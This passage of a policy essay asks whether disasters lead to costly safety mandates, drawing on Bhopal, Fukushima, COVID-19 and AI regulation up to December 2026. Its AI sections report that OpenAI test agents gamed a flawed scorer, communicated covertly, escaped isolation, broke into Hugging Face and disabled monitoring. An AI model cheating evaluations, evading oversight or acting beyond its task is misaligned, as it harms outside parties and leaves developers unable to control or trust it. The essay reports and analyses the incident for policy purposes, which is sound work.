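| Bhopal, 1984 | 3,787 to over 20,000 | 22 for disclosure, 86 for engineering | Yes, for disclosure | Congress, then agencies | Partial | 0.2% of chemical and refinery sales | Exemptions and less disclosure from 1999 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | 6 | Yes, in part | Agency | Close | 0.3–1.5% of Gulf oil and gas sales | Partly loosened in 2019; bureaus merged in 2026 |
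| Fukushima, 2011 (Japan) | 1 from radiation by the official count, hundreds or more from the evacuation | 28 | No | New agency and local governments | Close for the standards, poor for the long shutdown | 0.65% of national income a year for replacement fuel | Reactors restarting, standards still in force |
| Fukushima, 2011 (Germany) | None in Germany | 3 | Yes, the phase-out plan of 2000 | National government | Poor | 0.1–0.3% of national income a year | None |
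| West, Texas, 2013 | 15 | 45 | Yes, for safer technology | Agency | Poor | About 0.01% of sales | Repealed, restored, and under threat again |

The cost shares are rough. For the American engineering rules, each share is the estimated compliance cost divided by the industry's sales at the time. Sales were about $44 billion for nuclear electricity from 1980 to 1982, $450 billion a year for chemicals and refined oil in the early 1990s, $26 billion a year for Gulf oil and gas in 2016, and well over $1 trillion a year for the industries under the 2017 chemical rule. None of these rules cost more than about 3 percent of sales, though the burden on an old reactor or a small company could be much heavier.

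The largest cost figures come from delay and lost output. Peltzman tried to count drugs that companies never developed, and the Japanese figure is the cost of fuel to replace power from idle reactors. Official estimates for the other rules mostly leave out such losses, which is partly why those rules look cheaper.

### How Congress voted after five disasters

We can't judge from eight famous responses whether disasters usually make legislators more willing to regulate. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Matthew Kahn tested this with five events: Love Canal in 1978, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl in 1986 and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989. He began with 380 House votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, which grades members of Congress on the environment, considered important. Fifteen of them came soon after one of the disasters and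 dealt with a related hazard.

Kahn compared how each representative voted on those fifteen with how the same person voted on other environmental questions in the same year. In simplified form, he estimated:

chance of a pro-environment vote = member's usual rate + effect of the year + B × (1 if the vote is linked to a disaster, 0 if not)

Kahn also adjusted for each member's general ideology. He found that representatives were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side after a disaster, the opposite of what we would expect if disasters won legislators over. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss a vote linked to the disaster, against a usual absence rate of 9.8 percent. Some opponents of the bills may have preferred to stay away while the public was watching.

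Support varied widely around the average. It was 15.1 points higher than usual on the Love Canal votes and 27 points lower on the Chernobyl votes. Liberal Democrats from the Northeast were the most likely to become more supportive, while Southern members mostly voted against the linked measures, except after Love Canal. On the one Bhopal vote, Democrats moved 6.5 points toward the environmental side and Republicans 16.1 points away from it.

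Campaign donations also mattered, at least among the roughly half of members whose records Kahn could match. His model predicts that a member with no corporate donations would be 5.7 points more likely than usual to support a linked measure. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the corporate share of a member's donations lowered support by 7.5 points.

Nuclear liability offers a more direct comparison, because the House voted on similar proposals before and after the two reactor accidents. A 1957 law limited what nuclear companies had to pay after an accident. The House rejected a proposal to remove the limit by 217 to 176 in 1975, and one to make reactor owners compensate victims fully by 300 to 119 in 1987. Among the roughly 130 representatives who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting greater liability to opposing it, and 5 switched the other way.

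This is useful evidence against the idea that a disaster changes everyone's mind, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Kahn had thousands of individual votes on only fifteen questions, so anything peculiar about one question affects hundreds of votes at once. His error estimates allow for similarities among one member's votes in a year, but not among different members' votes on the same question. Some of the votes are also only loosely linked to the disasters. The Chernobyl votes concerned a liability law that was about to expire and the long dispute over the Seabrook and Shoreham plants, both of which Congress might have debated without the accident.

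### Why the laws passed anyway

Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists propose bolder measures after a disaster. The average sponsor of a linked measure voted for the environment 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.9 percent for sponsors of other measures. When he controlled for the sponsor's record, using votes up to 1998, the effect shrank from −3.3 points to −0.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. A sponsor's record is only a rough guide to how strict a bill is, but this result makes it unlikely that disasters turn legislators against regulation. It is not evidence that disasters win over the average member, either.

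The study also leaves out most votes on which nearly everyone agreed, because the League of Conservation Voters usually doesn't grade them. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the House voted 213 to 207 to remove the limit on liability for negligent companies. The next day it rejected a nearly identical amendment by 197 to 185, and then passed the whole bill by 375 to 5. Kahn's fifteen votes include the two close ones but not the last. The House and Senate had been deadlocked over oil spill liability since 1975. A disaster can make almost all members agree to do something while they remain as divided as before over how much companies should pay.

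A disaster also gives measures a chance to pass that they would otherwise lack. Suppose an ordinary environmental bill gets 56 percent of the House vote and a bolder bill after a disaster gets 51 percent. The bolder bill has less support but still becomes law if the Senate and president agree, and without the disaster it might never have come to a vote. The right-to-know amendment after Bhopal passed the House by 212 to 211.

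The environmental side won eight of the fifteen votes. It won seven of the eight on toxic waste, chemicals and oil, but only one of the seven on nuclear power, a vote to require the NRC to report on reactors' compliance. The NRC ordered most of the changes to reactors itself, so the roll calls don't include the most expensive response to any of Kahn's nuclear accidents.

Kahn considers most of the new programs small compared with Superfund, on which EPA had spent about $30 billion by 2000. The office that ran the chemical release inventory spent $6.6 million in 2004. But these figures cover only government spending, and companies pay most of the cost of a safety mandate.

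Attention faded quickly in his data. *New York Times* coverage of oil spills, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste returned to its normal level a couple of years after each shock. The number of congressional hearings, or references within hearings, that mentioned Three Mile Island fell from 52 in the 1979–1980 Congress to three in the 1987–1988 Congress.

### Disasters that changed little

Anyone who starts with famous laws and looks backward will overestimate how often disasters lead to strict rules. Suppose that 100 disasters lead to 20 strict rules, and governments adopt another 10 without a disaster. Two-thirds of the strict rules followed a disaster, but only one in five disasters led to a strict rule. We can infer very little about the second figure from the first.

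Studies that start with catastrophes and then look for policy change often find little. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters between 2007 and 2011 made more progress over the following four years in reducing the risk from floods, storms and other natural hazards. It compared 85 countries, using scores from 1 to 5 that governments had given their own progress on 22 activities.

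About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with worse disasters improved no more than the others, and often slightly less. Chile and Japan had both suffered disasters that were unusually severe by their own standards, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none. Governments may overrate their own progress, and a country that was already well prepared has less room to improve. Still, it would be strange for these two problems to hide a strong general effect so completely.

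American mass shootings are a harder test, because the two parties already disagree about the remedy. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* that shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening gun restrictions. But in states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws loosening them doubled in the year after a shooting. A mass shooting can therefore help whichever side already controls the legislature.

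Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, studied individual state legislators, much as Kahn had studied members of Congress. They scored 14,585 legislators on gun policy from 2011 to 2022 and followed 90 whose districts had one of 53 mass shootings. The average change in how these legislators voted was close to zero, and the data rule out all but fairly small shifts. A Republican legislator in California told the researchers that party leaders had threatened that each tweet about gun control would cost him or her a million dollars in the next election. The researchers could not confirm this.

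Natural hazards and shootings do not closely resemble industrial accidents, where one company is usually to blame and a regulator can order its competitors to change. Corporate scandals are a closer match. ECGI, a network of researchers on corporate governance, summarizes a study of more than 2,000 such scandals in 26 countries over two centuries. Scandals tended to come before new regulation, but new regulation also tended to come before scandals. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that the rules worked. That conclusion is too strong, because stricter rules can expose existing misconduct, and a financial boom can lead to both scandals and reforms.

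Some rules come about without a crisis. Wiener and his coeditors cite the Acid Rain Program, which limited pollution from power plants. Congress created it in the same 1990 law that ordered the chemical safety rules after Bhopal. The recombinant DNA guidelines and the Year 2000 repairs also came about without a crisis.

### Preparedness after COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest recent disaster that led to weaker preparations than its death toll would suggest. Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, reports seven million official deaths and 28 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected.

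Congress had been warned about the risks of a pandemic before COVID. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *If 167 hearings didn’t prepare Congress for the COVID pandemic, what will?* (2022) describes a study of earlier congressional hearings, at which witnesses discussed hospital readiness, treatments for coronaviruses and the disruption that closing schools would cause. But Congress tended to hold such hearings when a disease like Ebola was in the news and then lose interest.

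The main American law on preparedness is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes prompted by recent emergencies. After COVID-19, a far worse emergency than those, Congress let many of the act's provisions expire in September 2023. It temporarily extended several of them, but in March 2026 Reiling (2026), writing for a coalition of global health groups, still described the act's authorization as lapsed.

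Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023) reports that renewing the pandemic preparedness bill was considered essential at the start of the year, but disputes over COVID-19 overwhelmed the effort. Congress had done a little more while the pandemic was fresh. In December 2022 it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a large spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

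Pandemic funding has also shrunk. Abramsky (2026) writes in *Experts Sound the Alarm*, a critical article for the left-leaning outlet Truthout, that states and local communities have lost $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025. Some of this was probably emergency money that would have ended anyway, so the figure may overstate the loss of permanent capacity.

International efforts have done somewhat better, because governments at least negotiated a Pandemic Agreement through the World Health Organization. But an eighth round of talks on its last section ended in September 2026 without a settlement. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that the world is no safer from pandemics than before. During the recent mpox outbreak, vaccines took almost two years to reach affected poor countries, compared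 with 17 months for COVID-19.

COVID-19 is an imperfect counterexample to the pattern of catastrophes triggering costly safety mandates. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of preparing for a pandemic, and there is no industry that a regulator could order to fix the problem. People still disagree about how the pandemic began. Cullinan describes a commission that studied 20 countries and traced many failures to overcrowded housing, insecure work and mistrust of officials, which are much harder to correct than a faulty valve. Governments spent enormous sums on the emergency itself, but the case shows that even millions of deaths don't guarantee lasting preparation, especially when the emergency response becomes a partisan issue.

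### Why responses vary

*Policy Shock* tries to explain what kind of change follows a crisis, using ten case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. Most of the crises it covers had led to some regulatory change. That selection suits the book's question, but it cannot show how often crises produce change.

Balleisen, one of the editors, lists several factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change: earlier government attempts to pass reforms, the severity of the harm, clear victims and villains, how close the crisis seems, a persuasive account of what went wrong, and repeated events. He adds that the process often takes a decade or more.

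In his account, even a distant foreign accident seems close if the same technology is in use at home. This helps explain why Bhopal mattered so much in the United States, where Union Carbide had a similar plant, while Chernobyl mattered so little. The NRC concluded that American reactors had different designs and stronger containment, and that its rules already dealt adequately with the causes. But closeness does not easily explain Germany's reaction to Fukushima, since German plants were also better protected than the one that failed.

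The chemical industry's history also fits the pattern of repeated events. The leak at Institute followed Bhopal within nine months, and the expensive rules came only after the Texas explosions. A persuasive account is the hardest item on Balleisen's list to apply. Campbell's argument that untested drugs were a general danger looks persuasive partly because Congress accepted it. Unless we can judge how persuasive an account is before knowing the outcome, this item can explain almost any result.

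### Which patterns hold up

Preparation predicts how quickly a mandate follows a disaster better than the death toll. Congress was already considering a major drug bill when the scandals behind the 1938 and 1962 laws broke, and it passed each law within a year. Interior and the NRC could also act quickly because they already had the legal power, while the engineering rules after Bhopal first needed authority from Congress. But preparation doesn't guarantee speed, since EPA had both the legal power and an old proposal when the explosion in West, Texas happened, and still took almost four years.

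A ready proposal may also address the wrong problem, as it did after thalidomide, in Germany after Fukushima, and after the West explosion. Officials wrote or substantially reworked most of the best-fitting rules after the accident, including the new-drug section of 1938 and the blowout preventer rule of 2016. Congress quickly passed a rule that fitted the problem in 1938 because the remedy was simple. Deepwater Horizon was a complicated failure, and the most relevant equipment rule took six years.

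Legislators also seem to accept disclosure requirements more readily than requirements for expensive engineering, as they did after Three Mile Island and Bhopal. This pattern is plausible, but only a few cases support it.

Safety rules can last even after public attention falls, as it nearly always does. Premarket approval of drugs has lasted, and so has most of the equipment installed after Three Mile Island. Yearly expenses such as inspections are more vulnerable, as are duties that companies have not yet had to meet. The safer-technology rule was easy to repeal in 2019 because hardly any companies had spent money on it, so few had a reason to defend it.

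## AI rules and AI incidents up to late 2026

California, New York and the European Union have imposed binding duties on frontier AI developers, although AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to Bhopal or Deepwater Horizon. So far these laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, much like the 1986 right-to-know law. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, but by early December Congress had not passed a frontier safety law in response.

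### Three laws and a veto

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed with its author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

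A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
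| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; tell the state about serious incidents | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Test models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

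The main duties in both state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

None of these laws requires AI developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug. Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework, and its main obligation is to follow it. The EU act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find and allowing the European Commission to order a model off the market.

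The EU has postponed a different part of its AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. These rules had a deadline of August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators agreed to move it to December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties on frontier developers kept their original dates.

### What compliance costs

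Neither California nor New York seems to have published an estimate of what its law will cost developers. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its proposed rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that sells for €170,000, but that estimate predates the EU's rules for frontier models.

In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute roughly estimated the cost of complying with an early version of the RAISE Act by asking several language models how many hours a company would need in the first year. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, and the highest comes to $562,000 at $200 an hour. The method is crude, but even twenty times that amount, about $11 million, would be less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $7 billion that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. Developers' spending has grown a great deal since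 then. By comparison, the reactor changes after Three Mile Island cost 2 to 3 percent of nuclear electricity sales.

The laws also add little to what the largest developers had already promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. SB 53 usefully turned a promise that a company could quietly drop into a legal duty, but the largest developers were already bearing most of the expense.

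None of the three laws yet imposes a large cost. The EU act is the most likely to, because its duty to "reduce systemic risks" could require anything from better filters to delaying a model's release for months. The Commission gained the power to enforce that duty only in August 2026.

### Attempts to override the states

Even these modest laws have had powerful opponents in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December a coalition of technology companies, with help from the White House's AI adviser, tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill and apparently failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

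President Trump then told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to override state laws by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. By June the effort to withhold money had stalled in the courts, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports.

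The debate changed in April 2026, before the break-in, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterward, especially among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. Like the ozone hole, Mythos alarmed people without having any victims. An executive order on AI security followed within about two months.

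In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties for frontier developers and overridden state laws on how companies develop models, probably including all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework proposed so far, but still worse than no law at all because it would override so many state laws.

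### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks on their own, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Without being told to, some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, some after noting in their reasoning that it went beyond their task.

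The agents seem to have been trying mainly to raise their test scores. Many of them were working on problems that a flaw in the test had made unsolvable. They looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mostly for clues about how the scorer worked. They believed it would check whether they had reached the answer by the intended method. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

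METR's report covers about a week of activity. There was so much material that its investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. The report's broad outline is still fairly well supported, because it matches OpenAI's own account.

The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected. The break-in was therefore a near miss, though how close it came to catastrophe is debatable. The agents were trying to get test answers, not to do damage, but they picked their own target, and agents with the same skills could have done serious harm inside a hospital or an electric utility. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and predicts that many other models, including some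 that anyone can download, will soon be as capable.

As at Three Mile Island, there had been earlier warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and let testing resume, but the people in charge of that response did not know about the messages. Within days the agents were communicating again. OpenAI noticed on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

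METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major developers, according to The Decoder. These cases are better evidence about the risk than the absence of a disaster is, just as foam strikes were for the space shuttle.

### The bills that followed

On July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Fortune (2026) asked whether the break-in would finally lead to regulation. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act that same week. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Trahan cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not be kept from the public. The bill revised the sponsors' June draft, so the incident strengthened the case for it but had little to do with its contents.

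The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to have safety frameworks and submit to independent assessment. The Office of Rep. Obernolte says coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development, which spares smaller firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

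A second House bill, the "kill switch" bill, would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported it on July 23. Such a power helps only if someone notices the problem first, and in the July incident OpenAI could have stopped its own agents at any time but did not know it needed to.

Premarket approval would also have missed the incident, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did the damage during testing. Useful rules would have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories, such as how they isolate and monitor agents. SB 53 touches on this by requiring large developers to report to the state on the risks of using models internally. But its definition of a reportable loss of control requires a death or injury.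 Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, though lawyers could dispute whether the July incident met all of that clause's conditions.

By September the Senate was considering a potentially much more expensive draft bill, which would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found legislators more willing to regulate but no quick way forward. At the end of the month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity bills.

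Democrats then won both chambers, and AI safety became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He was answering a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), which complained that the Senate was acting too slowly and suggested considering a ban on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human control. Because developers increasingly use AI to do their research, such a ban could cost them far more than all existing laws combined, depending on how Congress defined it.

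These are still only proposals, but only four and a half months have passed, and even the 1938 drug law took eight. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the incoming majority wants to act next year, but any bill will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### California's lawsuit

State officials acted faster than Congress. In August a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On November 16 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company.

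*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misleading people about safety. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal category much older than AI, and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security.

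OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This defense may help it in court, but it is also a good argument for regulating the whole industry. Walter Campbell of the FDA made the same kind of argument about untested drugs in 1937. Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

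If California wins, a judge could impose larger costs on OpenAI than any legislature has. But the case may take years, and an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. At least eight other states are suing the company over a different kind of harm, alleging that ChatGPT has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. Legislators may care more about these alleged victims, who are identifiable people, than about a break-in that hurt nobody.

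### What developers gave up voluntarily

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack, delayed some of its training runs, and put more computing power into monitoring its agents. It also paused work on another model, Astra, after finding that the model could write working attacks on previously unknown software flaws, according to a news item on the page of ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The pause was short, since versions of Astra were on sale by the fall. OpenAI has not said how much these measures cost.

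Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse.

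This probably costs Anthropic more than complying with SB 53. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, for example, spends more than $1 billion in six weeks. Most of that money isn't wasted, because the computers can do other work and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. But Anthropic risks losing customers to rivals with newer models.

The safety benefit may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI is likely to advance, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but a small effect is plausible because one company is delaying one stage of its work while its competitors continue. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from safety work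 done during the delay, which could be much larger if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness.

### What voters say

More than half of voters in the November midterms called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to exit polls cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The subject hardly featured in the previous midterms. But the poll question combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike over electricity bills and water use, and it did not cover what voters wanted Congress to do.

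Gallup had asked a more direct question in spring 2025, more than a year before the break-in. It found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. As with disaster prevention, public indifference seems a smaller obstacle than organized opposition and disagreement over details. Still, it is easy to support slower progress in a survey that doesn't mention what respondents would give up for it.

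### Is deviance becoming normal in AI companies?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the drift that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. Their paper, published in September, draws on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and identifies four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger.
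- Past success gives false assurance. Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one.
- Division of labor keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything.
- Outside oversight weakens as regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and AI developers largely design and run their own safety tests.

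Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their paper cannot show how often companies with these problems have accidents, because they chose three famous failures to study. Their evidence about AI companies is also mostly indirect, such as the public resignations of safety researchers.

OpenAI's account of the break-in is more direct evidence, but only some of it fits. NASA's managers knew about the damaged O-rings and had come to accept them. The people who handled OpenAI's outage in early July apparently did not know that agents were sending one another messages, although colleagues had seen it in May. That is a failure to pass on information, the third mechanism, rather than acceptance of a known fault.

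Cheating is a closer match. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well, most of them harmless shortcuts. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that more elaborate cheating had been increasing during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had reinforced it. People who have seen hundreds of harmless shortcuts can easily assume that a dangerous one is harmless too, much as NASA did with falling foam.

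In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) also compare AI with Challenger, Bhopal and other disasters, and argue that developers rely too much on testing models in isolation. In their view, safety depends on how models, people, incentives and equipment work together. The break-in supports this, since it required an unsolvable test, weak isolation and poor communication between teams as well as a capable model. But Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is in itself a source of disaster, and that position is harder to maintain after 700 agents joined an attack that no person had ordered.

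Barkett and colleagues recommend safety staff who can stop a release and do not report to the managers who want it, written replies to every safety objection, and anonymous incident reports like those pilots file. They also want outside evaluators who do not need a developer's cooperation or money. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of the company's models. OpenAI decided whether to give the investigators access, which dates they could examine, and what non-public information they had to leave out.

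## Whether to wait for an AI disaster before imposing large costs

None of the AI laws in force imposes a large cost on developers yet, and the head of at least one AI company expects that to change only after a disaster. In a podcast quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says this executive, whom he does not name, doubts that governments will intervene effectively before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive sees such a disaster as the best case, because the alternative is a larger and perhaps irreversible one later. Russell gave much the same account at a summit in New Delhi, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has also warned that an AI "Chernobyl"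 is coming (Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

This is one unnamed executive's guess about politics, reported secondhand, and it gives a company that wants to keep going a convenient reason to do so. Chernobyl is also an odd model. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the accident, helped by an existing international agency that could draft them. But the treaties dealt with warning other countries and helping after an accident, and did not make anyone pay for safer reactors. American regulators decided that their own rules were already adequate.

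The executive is wrong if he means that governments and industries never act before a disaster, because biologists and CFC producers accepted costly precautions when nobody was known to have died. His prediction fits AI so far, since the July break-in hurt nobody and had not led to a costly federal law by early December.

Russell also says that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to stop, but only if every competitor agrees to stop too. DuPont similarly wanted a treaty that would bind its European rivals. But DuPont expected to sell more expensive substitutes for CFCs, while an AI company that stops improving its models has no such replacement to sell.

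### The case for waiting

Many opponents of early AI rules think governments do not yet know enough about what they would be regulating. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and disputes several versions of this view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once people understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors want strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy.

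The older cases give some support to those who would wait. In 1980 the NRC ordered utilities to install a water-level gauge before anyone knew whether a reliable one was possible, and that was after an accident had revealed the problem. We should expect more mistakes of this kind when there has been no accident to learn from.

Some AI rules decide which models to cover by how much computing power went into training them. But developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations. A threshold based on training compute may therefore miss some of the most capable systems.

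Early rules might also be hard to undo, but most of the evidence suggests otherwise. The NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines within a few years, and no company has ever had to meet the federal safer-technology duty for chemical plants. The 1938 drug law may be an exception, since critics of animal testing think it locked companies into the practice. Rules seem to last when companies have already paid to comply and would save little by stopping. A mistaken rule is therefore most likely to become permanent if it makes companies build something expensive.

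The loss of benefits is a more serious objection, because hardly anyone notices benefits that never arrive. The 1962 drug amendments probably made new drugs much more expensive to develop, and AI could help develop new drugs, among many other things. But this objection applies just as much to rules made after a disaster. A government that waits avoids the loss for a few years, but may then cause a larger one by acting in a hurry, as Japan did with its reactors.

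### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major laws usually take years. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Their previous *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk if AI suddenly became much more capable.

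*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms, although it accepts that early precautions are more likely to be counterproductive. It defers some other risks until researchers know more about the capabilities involved, because the concerns may turn out to be unfounded. According to the plan, researchers should be able to foresee these risks before any harm occurs, provided safety research speeds up too. That condition is demanding. OpenAI staff saw agents leaving one another messages in May 2026, but the company did not prevent the attack in July.

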